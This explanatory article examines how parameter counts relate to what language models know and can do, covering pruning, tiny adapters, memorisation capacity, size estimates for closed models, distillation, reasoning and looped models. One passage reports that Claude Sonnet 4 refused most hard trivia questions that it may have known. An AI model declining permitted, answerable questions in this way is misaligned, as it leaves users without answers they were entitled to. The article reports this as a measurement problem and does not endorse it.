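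Larger models seem to tolerate pruning better. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed at least half the weights of models with about 175 billion parameters, with little effect on perplexity. The removed weights may still have been useful during training. Removing half the weights shrinks the file by less than half, because the file also has to record which weights were removed. If that takes one bit per original weight, a 16-bit model with half its weights removed needs 9 bits per original weight, and a 4-bit model needs 3.

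### Reasoning with 13 trained parameters

To adapt an existing model, developers often keep its weights fixed and train a small addition to them. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix:

new W = W + AB

If A is a single column and B a single row, the addition is a rank-one change, like a ROME edit. A 3,072 × 768 weight matrix then needs only 3,840 trained parameters. *Tina* (2025) used LoRA and reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model in reasoning. Because the addition is separate, users can switch it on or off without keeping a second copy of the model.

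Even the smallest LoRA addition has about 3 million parameters in a model with 8 billion. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this number much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It starts by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by strength, and selects the strongest two. The addition recombines these two pieces according to a small table, R:

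new W = W + UΣRVᵀ, where R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …

U, Σ and V describe the two pieces, and each P is a 2 × 2 table of random numbers. Training leaves all of these fixed and changes only the multipliers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many matrices can share. In the extreme case, one trained number controls the additions to every matrix in the model.

The 13 parameters in the paper's title are therefore new numbers, not 13 of the model's original weights. Together they adjust billions of those weights along directions fixed in advance. At 16 bits each, they take up 26 bytes.

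The researchers trained the multipliers with reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each maths problem, a program checked the final results, and training made the correct answers more likely. The paper reports these scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, after training on difficult maths problems:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Average of six maths tests |
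|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the average improvement from training all of the model's parameters, and training 196 produced 87 per cent. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier study, so differences in the set-up may affect the comparison.

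The paper's best-known result is less clear. After training on GSM8K itself, the model scored 91 per cent with 13 trained parameters. The paper describes this as a 15-point improvement from 76 per cent, but its table lists a score of 88.2 per cent on the same test before this training. The paper does not explain the difference. Measured from 88.2 per cent, the improvement would be about 3 points.

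The training method made a large difference. With reinforcement learning, 120 parameters were enough for the model to reach 95 per cent on GSM8K. When Morris and colleagues trained it to imitate written solutions instead, it reached only 84 per cent with 120 parameters and 83 per cent with 13. The researchers suggest that imitation requires the model to absorb every detail of a solution, including wording irrelevant to the maths. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a signal of whether each answer was right, which is at most one bit per attempt.

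In a follow-up study, *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) found suitable values for the multipliers without calculating gradients. They tried different values, measured how many problems the model solved with each, and used a statistical model to choose the next values to try. They compared this search with reinforcement learning on 10 models from four families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. With up to four trained parameters, the search did about as well or better overall and used about 30 per cent of the training compute that reinforcement learning did. Such a search is practical only because there are so few values to choose.

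A method for solving maths problems probably wouldn't fit in 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They tested only maths, and the results varied between model families. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform as well, and hardly improved when fewer than five parameters were trained. Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, which would make the ability easier to bring out.

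The size of the underlying model also mattered. Training 13 parameters in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 produced 66 per cent of the average improvement from training all of them, but training 16 in the 3-billion-parameter version produced only 29 per cent. The smaller model needed 252 trained parameters to reach 80 per cent.

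## How much can a parameter store, and does a model's knowledge reveal its size?

A parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information. When researchers give language models more data than they can memorise, the models store roughly one to four bits per parameter in most experiments. Larger models can therefore know more facts, and in practice they do. One researcher has tried to estimate a closed model's undisclosed parameter count from the facts it knows, but the estimate changed several-fold depending on how he scored the test.

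### Filling a model until it stops learning

One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely answers, and a choice among 256 takes 8 bits. Nobody knows exactly how many bits of information Wikipedia contains, because a reader can guess much of the text from the rest. Researchers therefore train models on invented data, so they can calculate how many bits it contains.

Suppose a program invents a large number of people and gives each one a birth city picked at random from 256. A model that has learned nothing about a person can do no better than give every city a probability of 1/256. If the trained model gives the person's actual city a probability of 1/4, it lacks only 2 of the 8 bits and has stored the other 6. In general:

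bits stored = log₂(number of possible answers) − loss / ln 2

The loss here is −ln(1/4), or 1.39. Dividing it by ln 2, which is 0.69, converts it to 2 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used several kinds of invented facts and found that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter. *Linger and Lose* (2026) follows their procedure with short biographies, each with a name and six attributes. The researchers add up the bits a model has stored about all the people and divide by its number of parameters. To find the limit, they supply 2.25 bits of data per parameter, more than a model can store. A model with 50 million parameters, for example, gets 112.5 million bits.

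Models reach the limit of 2 bits per parameter only after long training. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached it after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but stored only 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times. The rest of the training data also affects how much knowledge a model stores. Labelling each text with its source website, such as wikipedia.org, significantly raised the amount, because the model could learn which sites were rich in facts.

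*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) recounts that rounding the weights to 8 bits made almost no difference to how many facts a model could store, but at 4 bits the capacity fell to about 0.7 bits per parameter. By these figures, 14 gigabytes could store 28 billion bits of facts as 14 billion parameters at 8 bits, but only about 20 billion bits as 28 billion parameters at 4 bits. The studies that favoured 4 bits or fewer measured general performance in models trained for low precision.

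### Random strings and a higher figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained hundreds of transformers, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on random data. Random data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took that level as the model's capacity.

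Memorising is harder to tell from learning with ordinary text, because a model may complete a sentence correctly just from having learned English. Morris and colleagues therefore separated what a model had memorised from its particular training texts from what it had learned about language in general. When the training text exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to generalise and memorised less of the specific text.

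The experiments behind the two figures differ in several ways, so the gap has no single obvious cause. A model trained on biographies has to connect each attribute to a name and learn the surrounding sentences, whereas a model trained on random strings only has to reproduce them. The set-up can also greatly lower the figure. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but used random labels, and its models stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

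*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much information LoRA adapters can store. The best result for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 2.0 bits per trained parameter. This is a lower bound, because training was short and the measure ignored sequences that the model had only partly learned. Some models' adapters scored zero when there were too many sequences to learn in the training time.

| What the model memorised | Bits per parameter | Total for 8 billion parameters |
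|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 GB |
| Invented facts, seen 100 times | 1 | 1 GB |
| Invented facts, weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.7 GB |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 0.8 GB |

Research from 2026 has not produced a single agreed figure. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) still describes capacity as growing in proportion to model size, at a few bits per parameter. It also reports that larger models memorise faster, and that the largest ones tested could memorise a random sequence after seeing it once. Faster memorisation matters because ordinary training text mentions many facts only a few times.

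### Two gigabytes of facts, but no addresses

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, of facts. If its file stores each parameter in 16 bits, the file takes up 16 gigabytes, eight times as much. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter is an average. A founding year picked from 512 possible years contains 9 bits, which is the capacity of four or five parameters, but no group of four or five parameters holds that year. For example, the edit that made a model place the Space Needle in Paris changed values throughout a whole matrix.

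The average also doesn't show how much a particular model knows. A developer can train a model on too little text to fill it, or on text with few facts. The capacity is an upper limit, so how much a model knows shows only the smallest size it could be.

### Factual recall in real models

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested how recall grows with model size by asking 38 models for scholarly references. Each model was asked to list ten on each of 24 topics, without searching. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A program compared each reference with online databases, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. The score ran from 0 for an invented or irrelevant reference to 1 for a correct and relevant one.

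Smith co-founded the company whose program checked the references, so his co-authors organised a separate test of it. Human reviewers examined 288 references and found no fakes that the program had accepted, though it had failed to confirm 17 real ones.

Among 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average score rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 79.4 per cent of the variation. Llama models did better than their size would suggest, while Gemma and Qwen models did worse. Two models of the same size could differ by as much as 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

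The researchers also fitted a formula to the scores on individual topics:

score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The formula gives these scores:

| Parameters | Topic with 100 works | With 10,000 works | With 1 million works |
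|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

A tenfold increase in published works raises the score about as much as doubling the parameters. The formula explains 60 per cent of the variation in scores. This is less than size explains in the average scores, because scores on individual topics vary more. The number of works is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears in the training text, which most developers do not publish.

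Recall grows only with the logarithm of a model's size, even if capacity grows in proportion to size, because a larger model's additional facts are increasingly obscure and a test of both common and obscure facts contains only some of them. For example, the papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Smith and colleagues attribute this pattern to superposition. In their account, facts interfere with one another less in a larger model, so the model is more likely to recall a rarely mentioned fact.

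Small models often invent references by repeating familiar elements. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion total parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on school dropout in rural areas. By the fitted formula, reaching 0.90 on that topic too would take tens of trillions of parameters, so using a search engine would be much cheaper.

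For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count is the right measure of factual capacity, because any expert can hold facts even if the router does not choose it for most tokens. Smith and colleagues added such models to the comparison by total size, and the trend held across 28 models (R² = 0.712). In the experiments with invented facts, mixture-of-experts models likewise kept nearly all of their capacity while using a small fraction of their parameters per token. The comparison by Cheng and colleagues is more direct evidence, because it held the active parameter count fixed.

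### Models trained to know little

A large model doesn't have to know many facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of models with the same design, trained on the same amount of text. For one model in each pair, a program first replaced the names of people, places and organisations with labels such as PERSON184. A name kept the same label within a document but got a new one in the next, so the model could follow a story without learning lasting facts about anyone in it. The program left numbers and dates alone and missed 10 to 13 per cent of the names.

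After further training on each test, the two versions of a model with 3 billion parameters got these percentages of answers right:

| | LAMA, from memory | LAMA, with text | SQuAD, from memory | SQuAD, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40.3% | 46.8% | 39.7% | 50.5% |
| Knowledgeless model | 3.8% | 49.8% | 1.9% | 53.9% |

The knowledgeless model could answer almost none of the factual questions in LAMA and SQuAD from memory, but it did slightly better than the ordinary model when given a text containing the answer. In another experiment, a search program supplied Wikipedia passages to models with 1.7 billion parameters. The knowledgeless model scored 63.4 on TriviaQA, compared with 52.8 for the ordinary one, and it more often declined to answer.

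Recall collapsed partly because the researchers also replaced the names in the questions, and no model could identify PERSON184's birthplace without further information. The results with supplied text are more informative because they show that a model can learn to read and use facts without storing many of them. So far this applies only to small models trained on up to 20 billion tokens. Users would also need the same program to replace names before each question and restore them afterwards.

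### Estimating a hidden size from 1,400 questions

Anyone who judged the knowledgeless models' size by their recall would greatly underestimate it. Ordinary models vary less in how much they recall for their size, and Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used their recall to estimate the sizes of closed models. (This is Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, not Allen-Zhu's co-author.) He argued that better training can teach a small model to reason, but that a model can't work out the year an obscure town was founded by reasoning, so it has to use parameters to store it.

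The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. A question in the easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, one in the second tier asks for the composer of the *Enigma Variations*, and one in the fifth asks for the year Eliot, Maine, was founded. One in the hardest tier asks which body of water a small river in northern Russia flows into. About a quarter of the questions ask for a computer scientist's research field and one item connected with their work, such as a paper or an employer.

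Li sorted the questions into seven tiers by giving them to six models of increasing size, from 0.5 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, and then to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is unknown. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. None of these models could answer the questions in the seventh tier. A model's overall score is the average of its scores on the seven tiers.

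He then tested 93 open-weight models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. The line explains 91 per cent of the variation in scores. When he left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent were within a factor of two.

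The sorting makes some of this regularity inevitable. The five models of known size that define the first tiers differ by factors of about 4 to 15, and each should master one more tier than the last. That alone would produce a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase in size. But the sorting does not guarantee that the other open-weight models will lie close to the same line, and Smith and colleagues found a similar relationship with quite different questions.

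To estimate the size of a closed model, one reads the line in the other direction:

parameters in billions = 10^((score − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. A score 10 points lower would give 1.1 trillion, and one 10 points higher would give 20 trillion. Each ten-point change multiplies or divides the estimate by 10^(0.10/0.159), or about 4.3. Changes in the score that have nothing to do with size affect the estimate just as strongly.

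### Why the first estimate was too precise

The 4.7 trillion figure comes from a revised version of the paper. The first version put GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, and that number spread quickly on social media. Two outside researchers then reran the analysis with the published code and found two main problems.

One was in the scoring. The first version gave a point for a correct answer, nothing for a refusal and minus one point for a wrong answer. A small model that guesses at hard questions might get 5 right and 95 wrong out of 100, for an average score of −0.9. The paper said that negative scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess wrongly more often, and so made the line flatter. On a flatter line, the same difference in score implies a much larger difference in size.

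The two researchers also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4 per cent, as ambiguous or wrong, most of them in the harder tiers. Many asked about a scientist who shares a name with other scientists, so a model could give a correct answer about the wrong person. After removing these questions and letting scores fall below zero, they estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They did not claim that 1.5 trillion was the true size, and their version fitted the open-weight models less well than the original did.

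In reply, the author accepted the criticism and conceded that the method could not currently give reliable parameter counts for closed models. He had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days, without outside review. He also listed estimates for GPT-5.5 under other reasonable choices, such as a smaller penalty or a line fitted only to mixture-of-experts models. These ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

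In the revision, Li dropped the penalty for wrong answers, which means that no score can be negative, and removed 89 questions. The choice of scoring still matters:

| Questions and calibration | Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative scores raised to zero | R² for open-weight models | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 point | yes | 0.917 | 9.7 trillion |
| Outside check | 1 point | no | 0.815 | 1.5 trillion |
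| Revision | none | not needed | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion |
| Revision | 0.25 points | no | 0.931 | 3.0 trillion |
| Revision | 1 point | yes | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion |
| Revision | 1 point | no | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion |
| Revision | 2 points | no | 0.723 | 0.97 trillion |

Rules that fit open-weight models about equally well give estimates of 3.0 and 4.9 trillion parameters, so a good fit alone can't show which estimate is right. Li chose no penalty because it leaves nothing to adjust, not because it fits best.

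The revision also gives ranges that should contain the true size 90 per cent of the time:

| Model | Score | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.94–9.6 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.62–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

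The first four ranges overlap so much that even their order is uncertain. The ranges are probably still too narrow, because only a couple of the open-weight models had a trillion parameters or more, so estimates above that size extend the line beyond most of the data.

### When a model knows but does not answer

Under the revised scoring, a refusal counts the same as ignorance, so a cautious model appears smaller than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 per cent. On the line, those scores correspond to 1.1 trillion parameters and about 49 billion. But Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent of the questions in the fifth tier, while the older model refused 15 per cent. Sonnet 4 may well know many of the answers it withheld, though the test can't show this.

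Penalising wrong answers raises the estimated sizes of cautious models relative to those of other models. With a penalty of 2 points and negative scores set to zero, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion parameters, and the estimate for GPT-4.1, which guesses freely, falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

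Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers can also change its score. The average gain over 30 pairs was only 2.3 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3, which would multiply its estimated size by about 12 even though its parameters were the same.

Scores also depend on how often a fact appears in the training text. Among things with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73 per cent of the time but the right founding year only 47 per cent. Most texts that mention a famous bridge, for example, leave out the year it opened. A developer could therefore raise a model's score without adding parameters by training it on more reference works.

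### What survived the criticism

The two outside researchers confirmed three of the paper's findings. Recall of obscure facts rises with the logarithm of size in open-weight models. In mixture-of-experts models, it follows the total parameter count more closely than the active count. In the revision, the total count explains 67 per cent of the variation in recall among 41 such models, and the active count explains 41 per cent. This gap may overstate the total count's advantage, because active counts vary less between models, which limits how much of the variation in recall they can explain.

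Third, models of a given size have not become noticeably better at recalling obscure facts. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Scores at a fixed size rose 0.13 percentage points a month, with an uncertainty range of −0.04 to 0.33, so the true change could be zero. If factual recall had improved as fast as capability density, a measure of how much a model can do for its size, scores would have risen about 1.3 points a month. The outside researchers also found no clear trend, even when comparing only models from the same developer or family.

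This rules out the tenfold yearly gain that the trend in capability density would imply, but not slower progress. The upper end of the margin, 0.33 points a month, would be almost equivalent to doubling a model's size every year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. Newer models have therefore become much better at reasoning for their size without storing many more obscure facts.

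### Estimates from speed and price

People usually estimate a closed model's size from its speed and price. To generate a token, the hardware has to read the active parameters from memory. Suppose a system can read 8 terabytes a second and generates 80 tokens a second for a single user. It can then read at most 100 gigabytes per token, enough for 100 billion active parameters at 8 bits or 200 billion at 4 bits.

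An outsider usually knows neither the hardware nor the precision. Providers also process many users' requests together, so one reading of the weights serves all of them. Prices include an unknown profit margin. According to Li, these unknowns make such estimates uncertain by a factor of two or more. His own method is less precise, with an uncertainty factor of about 3.2 in either direction, but it doesn't depend on the hardware.

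Speed depends mainly on a model's active parameters, while factual recall depends mainly on the total, so the two methods can give very different estimates for a mixture-of-experts model and both be correct. Li suggests combining them to narrow the range, but only the developers of a closed model can check the result.

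## Why can a smaller model outperform a larger one?

A parameter count leaves out how much text a model learned from, what its developers did after the main training, and how much the model computes before it answers. Any of these can outweigh a large difference in size.

### How well size orders current models

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, combines nine of them into an Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 of the index gave these scores in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models:

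| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 billion | 25 billion | 30 |
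| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Beam 1.0 | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

The 12 models form 66 pairs. The model with more total parameters scores higher in 48 pairs, lower in 16, and the same in two. Active parameters are a slightly worse guide, since the model with more of them scores higher in 44 pairs. These are prominent models rather than a random sample, so the proportions could differ for open-weight models in general.

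The largest model leads by 11 points. Mistral Large 4, the second largest, comes eighth, behind six smaller models. Qwen3.8 27B, the smallest, beats Beam 1.0, which has almost 19 times as many parameters.

Some smaller models also score higher than larger ones on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a statistical estimate of general ability based on many tests. The top score among models with 40 to 150 billion parameters is 284 (*Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*), but two models with 4 to 40 billion score above 300, one of them Qwen3.8 27B (*Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*). This can happen even among models from one developer. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 320 with 180 billion parameters, while its Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion scores 318 (*Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*).

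Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index can't be compared. Kimi K3, for example, scored 57 in the summer of 2026 but 44 after the tests changed.

### More text and better text

The rule that parameters and training tokens should grow together gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users may prefer to use more compute to train a smaller model, because that model will then need less compute for each token it processes or generates.

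The corrected Chinchilla formula shows what this exchange costs. Each model in this table has the same predicted loss as Chinchilla, 1.974:

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training compute | Operations per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 140 billion |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 70 billion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 35 billion |

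The 35-billion-parameter model takes 30 per cent more compute to train than Chinchilla. It then saves 70 billion operations on every token, so it becomes the cheaper choice once it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users. Halving the size again is much harder, as it takes eight times as much text. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the size term alone would exceed the permitted loss. (The last row lies far outside the training runs behind the formula, so it is only a rough guide.)

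Developers now train models on far more data than is compute-optimal. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. A 1.4-billion-parameter model in Ouro, a family of small models from 2025, was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, or 5,500 per parameter.

Better text has a similar effect to more text. Which text is useful depends on the model's purpose, but suppose half of a dataset is duplicates and spam that teach the model nothing. Replacing that half with useful text doubles the D in the formula without adding training compute. For a model like Chinchilla, this would lower the predicted loss by 0.017, about as much as doubling the number of parameters.

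### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. One version uses the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a training text contains the words "She poured the tea". Ordinary training at that point rewards the student only for predicting "tea". A teacher might give "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.3 and "water" 0.2, and the student then learns to match all three:

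loss = −(0.5 × ln p(tea) + 0.3 × ln p(coffee) + 0.2 × ln p(water))

Here each p is the student's own probability for the word. Without a teacher, the student would have to learn these proportions from many similar sentences, because estimating a probability of 0.3 to within about 3 percentage points takes more than 200 independent examples. But the student also copies the teacher's mistakes.

Another version uses the teacher's written answers as training text, so the developer doesn't need the probabilities. These answers can transfer whole methods, such as how to check a calculation. Developers of large models use this kind of training text too. Thinking Machines did something like this with its first model, Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. The final training phase used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines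 debuts first AI model* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that distillation does not use parameters especially well. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared several compressed models with the larger models they came from, and the pruned and distilled versions usually achieved less for their size. The comparison, which covers models from 2024 or earlier, doesn't show whether the small models would have been even worse without a teacher. That question is more relevant to someone who can only run a small model.

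### Training after pretraining

Pretraining, the main stage of training on text, teaches a model to continue a text as its author did, even though many authors make mistakes and few write down every step of a calculation. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards correct results instead. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, this training can make the successful kind of attempt more likely. A small model that reliably uses what it has learned can then outperform a larger one that doesn't.

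Further training in 2026 improved DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The preview version of Flash from April scored 40 on the Intelligence Index of the time, behind Pro's 44. A version from the end of July scored 50. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* attributes this improvement to a fine-tune, meaning further training of an existing model. Reinforcement learning may not account for all ten points, since fine-tuning can include other methods.

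OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, released in February and August 2025, are a well-known example of a developer shifting spending from pretraining to later training. OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count or training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. If that estimate is right, OpenAI gained more by expanding later training than it would have from a larger pretraining run.

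The gains from this kind of training are harder to predict than those from pretraining. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) review studies of reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. Some studies report that the gains shrink or level off as compute grows, while others report that they follow a steady power law. Researchers still debate how much this training contributed to recent advances in reasoning.

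### More computation for each answer

A model can also do better by writing more before it answers. It runs through all its layers again for each new token, and later passes can use the intermediate results it has written. To add 20 numbers, for example, the model can write down a running total after each one instead of finding the sum in a single pass.

Qwen3.8 27B shows how much this can matter. Its developer offers several levels of reasoning effort, and Artificial Analysis tested four of them:

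| Setting | Progress Index |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 262 |
| Low | 283 |
| Medium | 290 |
| Extra high | 303 |

Without reasoning, the model matches K2 Horizon 7B, which scores 263 with about a quarter as many parameters. At its highest reasoning setting, it beats every listed model with between 40 and 150 billion parameters.

The extra text takes more computation. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that an older model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 37 on the Intelligence Index without reasoning and wrote 25 million tokens during the tests. With reasoning, it scored 5 points higher but wrote four times as many tokens. A dense model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations per token, and one with 108 billion parameters needs four times as many. The smaller model therefore loses its computational advantage if it has to write four times as much.

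Two models of similar size and ability can also differ in how many tokens they generate. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gives 40 points each to Inkling Small, which has 12 billion active parameters, and the April version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 13 billion. Inkling Small generated about 24,000 tokens per task and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 45,000. Computation is usually estimated as proportional to active parameters times tokens, so DeepSeek V4 Flash used about twice as much for the same score.

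### Running the same layers again

A looped language model sends each token through some or all of its layers more than once, which adds computation without adding parameters. Raschka explains in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that Nanbeige 4.2 3B runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice, so each token passes through 44 layers. Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, repeats only its middle layers. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), the first six and last six of its 24 layers run once and the 12 in between run three times, so each token passes through 48 layers.

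Suppose a model has to name the county where the author of *Emma* was born. It has to identify Jane Austen first, then Hampshire. If layer 10 produces "Austen" but the weights linking Austen to Hampshire are in layer 5, a single pass can't use that link after finding Austen, because layer 5 has already run. If the model runs its layers a second time, layer 5 receives layer 10's result and can supply the county. An ordinary model, which runs its layers once, would need a second copy of the link in a later layer, or would have to output "Austen" as text first.

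The Ouro models of 2025 were the first large test of the idea in language models trained on trillions of tokens. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports that Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters performed as well as standard transformers with 4 and 8 billion. The Ouro researchers also used invented biographies to test whether looping helps models with 1 to 40 million parameters store more knowledge. According to slides from the ASAP Seminar, models that ran their layers four times stored about 2 bits per parameter, the same as models that ran them once. But the looped models were as good or better at questions that require combining several facts.

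In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), looped models did better than standard models with the same number of parameters in most categories, especially reasoning. They typically did worse on knowledge and general language prediction than standard models that applied the same number of layers, counting repeats, and so had more parameters. *Tying the Loop* also cites a study in which each additional pass contributed much less than an additional set of layers with its own weights.

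*Closing the Loop* (2026) also compares training compute. Its looped model, trained on 310 billion tokens, came close to a dense model with 3.9 billion parameters on reasoning and reading comprehension. The looped model had 37 per cent as many parameters and used the same computation per token when run, but it took 1.4 times as much compute to train. That is roughly as expected, because it made four passes in training and only three in the comparison. Looping therefore saves memory more clearly than compute, which makes it useful on a laptop or phone.

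Inkling 2 Mini, for example, has 26.4 billion parameters, and its weights take up about 20 gigabytes. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it an Intelligence Index score of 20, the same as Qwen3.8 27B in the table. Thinking Machines also built a research version with a variable number of passes and tested it on problems it had to solve without writing out any reasoning. Going from one pass to three raised its "time horizon", a measure of how long a task a model can manage, from 16 to 37 seconds. On a test of chained logical operations, it kept improving up to ten passes, though it had never made more than five in training. Both results come from Thinking Machines, and nobody has confirmed them independently.

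An extreme example is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in 2025. It has 7 million parameters, fewer than a tenth as many as GPT-2 small, and uses them repeatedly to revise a draft answer. It solved about 45 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one, and about 8 per cent of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. It outscored many far larger language models of the time, but large general-purpose models have since overtaken it. The tiny model learned only from puzzles of this kind, including many recoloured and rotated copies, and can't read or write text. Its success shows that one narrow skill may need very few parameters.

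### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues tried to put a number on how much models achieve for their size. They define a model's capability density as:

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a model with 7 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 14 billion has a density of 2.

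No complete set of reference models exists, so the researchers estimated how such models would perform:

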